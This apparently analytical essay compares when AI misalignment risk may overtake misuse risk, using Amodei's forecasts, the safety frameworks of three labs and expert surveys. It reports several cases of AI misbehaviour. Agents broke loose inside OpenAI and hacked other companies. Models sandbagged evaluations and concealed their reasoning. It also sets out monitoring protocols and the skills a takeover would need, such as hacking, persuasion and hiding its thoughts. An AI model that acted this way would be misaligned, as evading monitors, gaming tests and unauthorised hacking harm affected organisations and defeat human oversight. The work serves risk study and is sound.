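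Part of the nine-month shift may also come from a lower threshold for severity. A botnet that does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would exceed the $100 billion that Karnofsky used for his tripwires, but it would be much less severe than the military takeover of the world that Amodei considered in January. Amodei's worry about the botnet therefore doesn't imply that AI could take over the world by September 2027.

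The gap looks longer if it starts when misuse became possible. Anthropic discovered in March 2026 that Mythos could hack as well as a nation state, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post for the first anniversary of the book of that name. An internet takeover between March and September 2027 would come 12 to 18 months later. For biology, the gap would be about two years, counting from mid-2025, when Anthropic first released a model under its level-3 protections. That is close to the interval in *AI 2027*. But in June 2026 Amodei still said biological risks might come soon. If he meant that the misuse he had warned the Senate about was still ahead, there may be hardly any gap.

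His emphasis has also changed. In 2023 he asked senators to concentrate on misuse. In September 2026 he gave two reasons for slowing down, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the OpenAI incident, and both are mainly about losing control. He still listed cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks, and he didn't write that he now considers misalignment the larger danger. He may have emphasised misalignment because it is the risk that extra time would reduce most. He thought that slowing down for even a year or two could greatly reduce it if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

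The September argument also reverses the order of events in *AI 2027*, where AI may be able to survive by itself months before any system turns against its developer. Amodei thinks the OpenAI agents were already misaligned enough to be dangerous and lacked only the ability. If he is right, AI will be dangerous as soon as it is capable of catastrophe, and misalignment risk could catch up with misuse risk sooner. A possible objection is that the agents' aims were narrow, and a swarm pursuing a better test score may have little reason to take over the internet, however capable it becomes.

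### How the 2023 forecast turned out

The period covered by Amodei's Senate forecast ended in July 2026. He was largely right about capability, particularly in cyber, which he had named alongside biology. By January 2026, he had reported that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened on a large scale, some for state-sponsored espionage. Mythos also arrived during the forecast period.

The biology forecast was roughly on time but perhaps a little early. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its level-3 protections in mid-2025, just as the forecast window opened. But the testimony had warned of models that could fill in *all* the missing pieces, and in January 2026 Amodei wrote only that models were likely approaching that point.

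The large-scale destruction Amodei warned of has not happened. As of January 2026, people had used language models in attacks, but not in biological ones. This doesn't refute his forecast, which was only that people *could* misuse AI in this way if developers took no precautions. The forecast is hard to test, because developers' safeguards may have prevented an attack, or nobody capable of one may have wanted to carry it out. Amodei raises the second possibility because making a bioweapon would take months even with an AI's guidance, and most of the disturbed individuals he worries about may lack the patience.

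The testimony was less accurate about misalignment, for which it gave no date. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July, three years after Amodei had called such risks distant. Franzen (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* that no catastrophic harm resulted. Cyber misuse and misalignment had therefore both produced real incidents by the end of the window, but neither had produced a catastrophe. A senator who read the testimony in 2023 would probably have expected a much longer gap between the two kinds of incident.

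Amodei's other forecasts suggest how much error to allow for. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". In March 2025 he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't specify whose code, but ten months later he wrote that AI was writing "much of" the code at Anthropic, which suggests his forecast was too early.

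An error of a year or two is larger than the gap in the last row of the table. But the errors in the two horizons are probably related, because both depend on how fast AI improves. If progress is slower than he expects, biological misuse and dangerous swarms will both come late, and may still come in the order he predicted.

### Probabilities for misalignment alone

Unlike Amodei, who gives dates, other researchers have given probabilities. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

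Hubinger's figure seems to be a cumulative risk from misaligned AI, as the rest of his post suggests. We can't use it alone to find when misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk, because it doesn't include an estimate for misuse or show how the risk is spread over the decade. If the total is exactly 10%, the hazard is about 1% a year when spread evenly over the decade, or about 2% a year if it all falls in the last five years. The misuse hazards in the table below are invented.

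| Yearly hazard of extinction through misuse | Misalignment hazard spread evenly | Misalignment hazard all in years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Misalignment ahead from year 1 | Misalignment overtakes in year 6 |
| 1.5% | Misalignment never ahead | Misalignment overtakes in year 6 |
| 3% | Misalignment never ahead | Misalignment never ahead |

People who accept Hubinger's number could still think that misalignment risk already exceeds misuse risk, will overtake it in the 2030s, or won't overtake it within the decade.

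Geoffrey Irving's estimate is higher and even harder to turn into a yearly hazard. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He thought people's actions over the next two to ten years would determine the outcome, but the deaths could come later. He also said the figure was not precise. It mostly reflects his view that several basic disputes about AI are unresolved and will stay that way until it is too late to change course.

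His reasoning says more about timing than the number does. As *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarises the essay, Irving thinks a superintelligent system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone:

- hacking, to take over computers and move between them
- persuasion, to get people to act for it
- concealing its thoughts, which he finds increasingly common in the newest models
- planning and coordination among many agents

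He points out that these are very close to abilities that companies deliberately train for. Hacking and persuasion are also useful to criminals. If he is right, a misaligned system needs few abilities beyond those companies would build anyway, which weakens the argument that misuse must come long before misalignment.

Greenblatt's figures are more useful than Hubinger's or Irving's for estimating when misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk. He estimated both the risk of AI takeover and the risk of all catastrophes combined, and the difference between them is an upper limit on misuse risk. Hubinger and Irving each gave only a single total, which covers only extinction, and misuse may never have been a much larger extinction risk than misalignment.

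### Whether company leaders can be trusted on this

Company leaders make money from AI, and warnings about its power can serve to advertise it or hold back competitors. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that, after the September essay, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power in Anthropic. Trent (2026) argued in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that existential risk serves as Anthropic's marketing and that a slower frontier would keep competitors out. The business news site Quartz had already described the January essay as partly "a positioning statement".

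Self-interest could bias estimates of when misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk if it distorts what company leaders say about one risk more than the other. Warnings about misuse especially hurt downloadable models, because anyone can remove their safeguards, so a company that sells access to closed models may benefit from such warnings. Warnings about misalignment also reflect badly on the company's own products, but they support a slowdown, which could protect the leading companies. A cynic could therefore suspect Amodei of exaggerating misuse risk in 2023 and misalignment risk in 2026, in which case the gap between them in his statements would have shrunk without any change in the actual risks.

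Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a marketing problem. He argues that people worry about AI because its risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. Some of Anthropic's decisions support him, because they were costly or at least inconvenient. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first model for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. In September 2026 he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's, whether or not competitors did the same. When Anthropic helped shape state laws on AI, it tried to exempt smaller companies, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to shut out newcomers. Neither his argument nor these decisions address Palihapitiya's complaint about open models.

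Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both endorsed the September essay on the day it came out. Their support is weak evidence, because a slowdown might protect their companies' positions too, and Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Coxon's statement is stronger evidence, because he left the industry altogether. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but his statement is unlikely to be marketing, because he wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Coxon's and Hubinger's statements make it less likely that the worry about misalignment is only marketing, but they don't support Amodei's 6 to 12 months or any other specific gap between the two risks.

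Amodei's September warning has a deadline of September 2027. If AI keeps improving at the current pace and no swarm comes close to being able to take over the internet by then, he will have been too pessimistic. But if companies slow down as he asked, the absence of such a swarm will be very weak evidence about whether he was right.

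## Developers' safety frameworks and the order of their thresholds

Amodei's dates are one person's forecasts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also each published a safety framework, a standing policy on what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Each company promises to add safeguards once its models can do particular dangerous things, rather than on set dates. The order of those abilities is a clue to which danger the company expects first.

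### How a capability threshold works

To set a capability threshold, a company starts with a threat, such as a novice making a known pathogen. It works out which abilities the novice lacks, writes tests of whether a model can supply them, and picks a score that would concern it. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards before releasing it. At the highest thresholds, the company needs safeguards even during development.

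OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much judgement this takes. OpenAI thinks that novices mostly lack laboratory skill, including knowledge that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down, so it gave Astra four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. On one of them, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions, the pass mark was 80% and Astra scored 63%. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to be cautious, which raises the score to 90%. On that basis Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided to treat it as able to help novices make weapons, though it noted that further laboratory studies might change this.

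A threshold isn't a claim about which risk is larger, so any crossing point drawn from a framework is an inference. The order of the thresholds does narrow it down. Suppose a company acts whenever the unmitigated risk from either danger reaches the same level, *L*, and both risks rise with capability. If its misuse threshold comes before its misalignment threshold, then:

- below the misuse threshold, both risks are under *L*, and either could be larger
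- between the two thresholds, misuse risk is above *L* and misalignment risk is below it, so misuse is larger
- above the misalignment threshold, both risks are over *L*, and either could be larger.

Misalignment risk therefore can't permanently overtake misuse risk until models reach the misalignment threshold. The thresholds don't give a capability level by which misalignment risk must overtake misuse risk.

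This doesn't hold for residual risk. If safeguards remove 90% of misuse risk as soon as it reaches *L*, misalignment risk becomes the larger of the two once it exceeds a tenth of *L*. That could happen well before the point at which the company has promised to act on misalignment.

### What Google DeepMind assumes about AI progress

Shah and colleagues argue that developers need to prepare in advance for harm severe enough to hurt humanity as a whole, rather than release a product in stages, watch for harm and fix what goes wrong, as they can with most technologies. They compare this to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had to show by calculation that a nuclear weapon would not ignite the atmosphere. But preparing in advance means acting on little evidence, and some of the safeguards may turn out to be useless or harmful. They therefore propose preparing now for dangers that could follow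 from improvements they can already foresee, and leaving others, including superintelligence, until there is more evidence.

Deciding what is in view requires some assumptions about how AI will develop, and four of these do most of the work.

Google DeepMind sees nothing that would limit AI to human-level capabilities. The further a system surpasses people, the harder it is for them to supervise, so the company wants AI to help people oversee AI.

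Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" describes the arrival date of powerful AI as very uncertain, but treats 2030 as plausible. Because that is so soon, the paper proposes an "anytime" approach, made up of safeguards that a company could put in place quickly if necessary. It therefore concentrates on methods that fit into the way companies already train models, and gives less attention to research that might offer stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time.

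They also find it plausible that AI will automate scientific research, including AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. People would then have very little time to notice new problems, and AI might have to take over more of the safety work. They expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research about equally in the near term, because the two share many tasks, such as running experiments and building datasets. They find it hard to predict which would gain more in the long run.

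The remaining assumption is approximate continuity, meaning that AI won't make a large jump in ability without a large increase in computing power or research effort. If so, researchers can test their methods on each generation of models and find their mistakes as they go. The methods also need to work only for the next few increases in scale, not for AI of every level of ability.

All of this assumes that companies keep building AI roughly as they do now, by applying more computing power and data to learning and search. The plan would become mostly unnecessary if this kind of progress stalled, and Google DeepMind would have to rethink it from the start if a different approach took over.

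The order of thresholds depends most on the assumption of continuity, which is that AI capabilities improve without large jumps. A model that went straight from chatbot to replacing all human work would pass every threshold at once, so their order would be uninformative. However, Shah and colleagues deliberately assume continuity only relative to computing power and effort, not calendar time. If research ran ten times as fast, a ten-month gap between a misuse threshold and a misalignment threshold would shrink to one month. The order would stay the same, but the company would have much less time than it had expected to build safeguards.

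### Tests for misuse, two lines of defence for misalignment

Google DeepMind bases its safeguards against misuse on tests of whether a model can help an attacker do severe harm. If it can't, the company can argue that the model needs no safeguards. If it can, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors users, restricts the most dangerous uses to vetted customers and guards the weights against theft. A team of testers then tries to break these safeguards. Because real attackers may put in far more effort, the testers get advantages such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

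The plan for misalignment has two lines of defence. In the first, the developer tries to train a model that has the intended goals. This depends on telling good answers from bad ones even when the model has knowledge its supervisors lack. One proposal is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge, so that one copy can expose a mistake the other hides. The developer also looks for unusual situations in which the model behaves badly and adds them to the training.

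The second line of defence is designed to work even if this training has failed. The developer treats the model as untrusted, limits what it can access and watches what it does. A monitor that needs little compute checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a better one that needs more. To see whether this works, testers can make a model try to cause harm and measure how far it gets, much as they would when testing for misuse.

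Only alignment training makes it safe to use one generation of AI to align the next. An aligned model will do its best at this work, but a misaligned one may quietly sabotage it, and monitors may miss the sabotage because research is hard to check. A company that relied mostly on monitoring could therefore keep misalignment risk below misuse risk for one generation of models, but have misalignment become the larger risk in the next.

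Shah and colleagues seem to have expected both dangers before long, but their remarks about timing are too vague to infer when misalignment risk would overtake misuse risk. In 2025 they thought that AI might soon be capable of cyberattacks, since a model had already found at least one unknown vulnerability in real software. On misalignment, they thought a developer could still argue that current models would be unable to do severe harm even if they tried, but that this argument "may stop applying soon".

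Another weakness of their plan for misuse is that it works only if dangerous abilities appear in large models that a few companies control. If people could build an equally dangerous system by combining parts that are easy to reproduce, restricting access to any one part would achieve little, and misuse could remain the larger risk for longer.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind sets out its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, in its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines them by what a model could do without additional safeguards, so they refer to unmitigated risk.

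Google DeepMind's treatment of misalignment has changed more than its treatment of misuse. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, covered both misuse and deceptive alignment, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies. It had two levels specifically for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. A model reached the lower level if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind couldn't rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. It reached the higher level if that remained true even when people or programs monitored its output. These are about the most direct misalignment thresholds that any of the three companies has written.

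*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, explains that Google DeepMind merged its misalignment thresholds with its thresholds for AI research in April 2026. This brings the company closer to Karnofsky and Greenblatt, who also expect misalignment to become most dangerous once AI can do AI research. Combining the thresholds is a reasonable simplification, because a model that does a company's research has both the skill and the access to sabotage that research. But a model that is mediocre at research may still have access to a power grid or a bank, and measuring its research ability would not reveal that danger.

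The same update added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. According to the commentary, these are an improvement, but the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some safeguards during ordinary development, before a model reaches a critical level. Outsiders therefore can't assume that risk goes unmitigated until that point and then drops.

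### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before either of the other two companies had a framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

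The 2023 version did not imply which danger would come first. A model belonged at level 3 if it either substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous abilities, and Anthropic left level 4 to be defined later.

Later versions of Anthropic's policy put misuse and misalignment at different levels. By May 2025, the policy had a level-3 threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The first threshold for AI research, at level 4, was for models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Once a model reached it, the company would have to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. The numbering suggests that Anthropic expected misuse to require action before misalignment did, though the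 policy gave no date for either.

Under that version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a new model could qualify for release if its abilities were far enough below every threshold. A model that had passed a threshold could also qualify, once Anthropic had added the level-3 safeguards and checked that the model didn't need stronger ones. Anthropic activated those safeguards that same month.

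In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a news summary, quotes the company as saying its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than expected. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian digest of the announcement, gives two more reasons: regulation had moved slowly, and a single company could hardly meet the higher levels' requirements alone.

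The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its main parts are a roadmap of safety goals and a series of published risk reports, and the old safety levels appear in an appendix. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has the same structure. With this structure, the order of thresholds is less informative about Anthropic than it was in 2025, but a risk report can address the size of each danger directly, which a list of thresholds cannot.

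### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* originally tracked cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy when it was published in December 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the list to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement is the closest of the three to a misalignment category, because the framework links it to "new challenges for human control of AI systems".

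OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each category. High is the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical is the ability to open up unprecedented ones. In the self-improvement category, a model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024, and it reaches Critical when it fully automates AI research.

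The categories don't each correspond to just one of the two risks. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique on the forum LessWrong, a High rating in biology calls for safeguards against theft and misuse. A High rating in cyber calls for those too, and probably also for safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally. The critique includes the "probably" because the framework's wording is unclear.

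OpenAI's models passed several of these thresholds within about a year and a half. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, and as High in cyber in February 2026. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. A model is Critical in cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

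On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Working alone, Astra had broken into a test build of a widely used browser in 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could probably have defended a lower rating, so the decision looks cautious.

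OpenAI thought a model this capable required safeguards against both attackers using Astra and Astra hacking somebody without authorisation. The same skill is dangerous in either case, which supports Ngo's argument that misuse and misalignment look more and more alike as agents do more of the work. It also means the Critical cyber threshold implies no order between the two risks, since both reach it at the same moment.

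In early September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High for self-improvement. About eleven weeks later, in November, it rated the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework to cover training as well as release. It had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems. It then required monitoring of all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier training run based on reinforcement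 learning before continuing it.

These changes put misalignment earlier in each model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, starts with containing models during research, then covers testing their alignment before staff use them, and then misuse at public release. Clare's model of a single system's life follows the same order, so it doesn't conflict with the order of the thresholds.

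### The thresholds compared

The table simplifies the thresholds. Anthropic's come from its 2025 policy. The Google DeepMind entry refers to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. That model had reached an early-warning level for weapons, but it was unclear whether it had reached the threshold itself. The orders in the last column are all inferences.

| Company | Misuse thresholds | Autonomy or AI research thresholds | Declarations, with dates | Implied order |
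|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation | Greatly speeding up or automating AI research, merged with misalignment in April 2026 | Early warning for weapons, August 2025 | Misuse first, on weak evidence |
| Anthropic | Level 3: helping people with basic training make such weapons. Level 4: substantially helping state programmes | Level 4: automating a junior researcher's work. Level 5: dramatically speeding up AI progress | Level-3 safeguards for weapons, May 2025 | Misuse first, gap unknown |
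| OpenAI | High: helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons, or scaling up cyberattacks. Critical: new kinds of pathogen or attack | High: a capable assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | Biology High, July 2025; cyber High, February 2026; cyber Critical, September 2026; self-improvement High, November 2026 | Misuse first, by 7 to 16 months |

Of the three developers, only OpenAI has enough dates here to estimate the gap between its misuse and misalignment thresholds. The gap began when OpenAI first rated a model High in biology, which calls for safeguards against misuse but not misalignment. It lasted 7 months if the High cyber threshold is used for misalignment, 14 months with the Critical cyber threshold, and 16 months with the High self-improvement threshold.

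If OpenAI will tolerate about the same amount of either risk, its unmitigated misuse risk was the larger of the two during that gap. Misalignment risk could then have overtaken it in February 2026 at the earliest, or in November if self-improvement is the better marker, but this may not have happened yet. The longer gaps are similar to the 12 to 18 months inferred from Amodei's warnings and a little shorter than the gap in *AI 2027*. This similarity supports all three only mildly, because people at these companies read the same forecasts and much the same research.

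The self-improvement threshold is an imperfect marker for misalignment because, like Karnofsky's research tripwire, it comes before a rise in both risks.

### Do thresholds follow danger or testing?

A company can set a threshold only for an ability it knows how to test. Misalignment is harder to test for than misuse, so misuse thresholds might come first merely because companies knew how to write them earlier.

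OpenAI's criteria give this objection considerable support. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions, and C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* lists measurability as one of them. In 2025 OpenAI put long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards into a separate group of "research categories". The Decoder describes these as areas that people don't understand well or can't yet evaluate properly. A misaligned model would need most of these abilities. The research categories have no High or Critical thresholds, so a model could become dangerous in these areas without crossing one.

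Events in 2026 also fit the objection. In September, after the July break-in, OpenAI still rated the more capable GPT-6 Astra below High for self-improvement. Misaligned agents can therefore do real damage before their developer thinks they greatly help with AI research.

Even where tests exist, they become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired its old tests for High cyber ability because recent models were too good at them. On another cyber test, Astra got a perfect score partly by using old vulnerabilities it had memorized. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from its training instead. OpenAI also found it difficult to decide what score should count as reaching the Critical biology threshold, and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

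A more serious problem is that a model could fail a test on purpose. Astra managed to underperform without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to, although OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety rules less often than the previous model. A misaligned model that did this without being instructed could appear to be below the self-improvement threshold when it wasn't, so the real gap between the two dangers could be shorter than the 7 to 16 months in OpenAI's declarations.

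Developers partly address the problem of poor tests by treating a model as dangerous when they can't rule out that it is. Anthropic did this for biology in 2025, and OpenAI did it for cyber in August 2026. Under this rule, poor tests make a company act too early, since an ability that is hard to measure is also hard to rule out. However, the rule helps only with abilities that a company tracks, so it doesn't apply to OpenAI's research categories.

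Companies have also begun to rely less on thresholds. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools, whatever its rating for self-improvement, and Anthropic's risk reports don't require a model to have crossed a threshold. The companies probably made these changes because they think the objection is at least partly right.

Shah and colleagues give the most principled reply, although they were writing about severe risks in general. They accept that a developer can't prepare for every danger before there is evidence of it. But if AI improves without sudden jumps, dangers that nobody can test for today should become apparent before they cause severe harm, and researchers can write the missing tests then. This argument is convincing about capability but much less so about timing, because if AI research also accelerates, as they think it might, evidence about misalignment could arrive only weeks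 before anyone needs it.

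## Surveys of experts and forecasters

A survey could show when respondents expect misalignment risk to overtake misuse risk if it covered the two risks separately and for several dates. None of the main surveys does both. In the most detailed recent study, 272 experts rated misuse and misalignment separately, but only for the five years to 2030. In another, forecasters gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, but only for the risk from AI as a whole.

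### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds. To qualify, each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Nearly half worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel also included specialists from the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

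The researchers presented experts with 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to environmental damage. For each one, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no measures aimed at AI. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

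Both scenarios include some mitigation, because business as usual includes whatever safeguards companies already had in 2025. The table gives the average chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Risk in the study | Closest category here | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Mostly misuse | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
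| AI with dangerous capabilities | Misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Centralisation of power | Includes human power grabs | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |

The misalignment figure without mitigations, about 17%, is inferred from Saeri and colleagues' statement that mitigations lower it by eight percentage points, to 9%.

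On these estimates, the cumulative risk to 2030 is higher for misuse than for misalignment, by about four percentage points under business as usual and three with mitigations. This ordering is an inference, since the researchers ranked 24 risks and didn't set out to compare these two. The difference could be due to sampling error, because the 17% estimate for misalignment is well within the interval for weapons and cyberattacks.

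The two figures also come from different groups. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, while 125 claimed it in misalignment. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. If that bias were stronger among the weapons specialists, it could explain the whole gap.

### Which side dangerous capabilities belong on

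The largest of the four figures is for dangerous capabilities, which Saeri and colleagues define as harms that could come about equally through misuse, misalignment or accident, so it can't be assigned wholly to either risk. They put a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon. They accept that the two categories overlap, and that an AI system helping somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

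How much the overlap matters depends on a split that the experts didn't make. Let *s* be the share of the dangerous-capabilities risk that comes from misalignment. If that risk doesn't overlap with the other two at all, and accidents are left out, then in percentage points

misuse ≈ 21.0 + 21.5 × (1 − *s*)

misalignment ≈ 17 + 21.5 × *s*

and misalignment is ahead whenever *s* is above about 59%. If the dangerous-capabilities figure only repeats risks already counted in the other two, misuse keeps its lead of four points. Experts who believed that most of the danger from such systems lay in the systems themselves could therefore have thought misalignment was already the larger risk.

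The other two categories are also broader than DeepMind's definitions. The weapons category includes autonomous weapons that an army builds and uses as intended, which wouldn't count as misuse under DeepMind's definition. The misalignment category includes AI that conflicts with ethical standards, even if its developer wanted it that way. It's hard to tell which figure would fall further under stricter definitions.

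### A broad definition of catastrophe

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any of ten areas of harm. Examples include more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion, the loss of power across several countries, the global collapse of democracy and a total surveillance state. These outcomes aren't equally bad, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

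The financial threshold is probably the easiest to reach, particularly for cyberattacks. One expert argued that AI-assisted attacks already do far more than $20 billion of damage a year, and treated that rate as catastrophic, presumably because it adds up to $100 billion over the five years. On this reading, the total damage from ordinary crime over five years could count as a misuse catastrophe.

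Most of the comments on misalignment describe something new. One expert imagined an AI system that runs laboratory experiments and, while trying to solve a problem for people, creates a virus that escapes. Another expected that by 2030 AI could complete tasks on its own that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for a misaligned agent to mount a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. The low financial threshold therefore probably raises the misuse figure more than the misalignment figure, and misuse might not have led if only mass deaths counted.

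The answer format may also have raised the figures. An expert who had no idea how bad a risk was and spread the points evenly over the five levels would give catastrophe 20%, almost exactly the panel's average for weapons and cyberattacks. Even with mitigations, the panel gave all 24 risks at least 5%, including toxic content, although one expert wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years. If the format added several percentage points to every answer, the experts' real views of misuse and misalignment differ more, in proportion, than the published figures do.

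The averages also hide disagreement among the experts. Misalignment is not among the five risks with the highest average severity, but false information is, even though it has only a 12.8% chance of being catastrophic. The most likely explanation is that the experts expect misalignment to do either little harm or a great deal. Some on the panel doubted that AI systems have goals at all, while others thought misalignment could go undetected through the first critical period. One expected many narrow systems that each do limited damage, which would make an outcome between those extremes more likely.

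Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. A figure of 17% could therefore combine answers from people who think misalignment risk will never overtake misuse risk and people who think it already has.

The panel gave all its answers in 2025, before Claude Mythos and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. It isn't obvious which of the two figures would rise more if the panel answered again.

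### Why a single date can't show a crossing

Even exact figures for cumulative risk by 2030 wouldn't show when misalignment overtakes misuse in annual risk. Suppose the misuse hazard is a steady 4.6% a year, which adds up to 21% over five years, while the misalignment hazard starts at 0.58% and doubles every year, which adds up to 17%. Misalignment just overtakes misuse in the fourth year, which begins in autumn 2028, but the cumulative risk from misuse is still higher in 2030. The Delphi figures also fit a case in which both hazards grow at the same rate and misuse is ahead in every year.

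### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. They answer new sets of questions in waves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of experts suffer from framing effects, selection bias and anchoring. Surveying the same people repeatedly doesn't remove these problems, but it helps separate real changes of mind from noise.

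The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill over a tenth of the world's population within five years. That threshold, more than 800 million people, is several hundred times the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths.

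They answered for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | About 12 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

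The institute says rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but not for 2030. The difference is probably because the scenarios describe AI only as it would be in 2030. A capable assistant is unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity before then. But in the 20 years after that, AI could become far more powerful even in the slow scenario, and some of the danger would arrive later.

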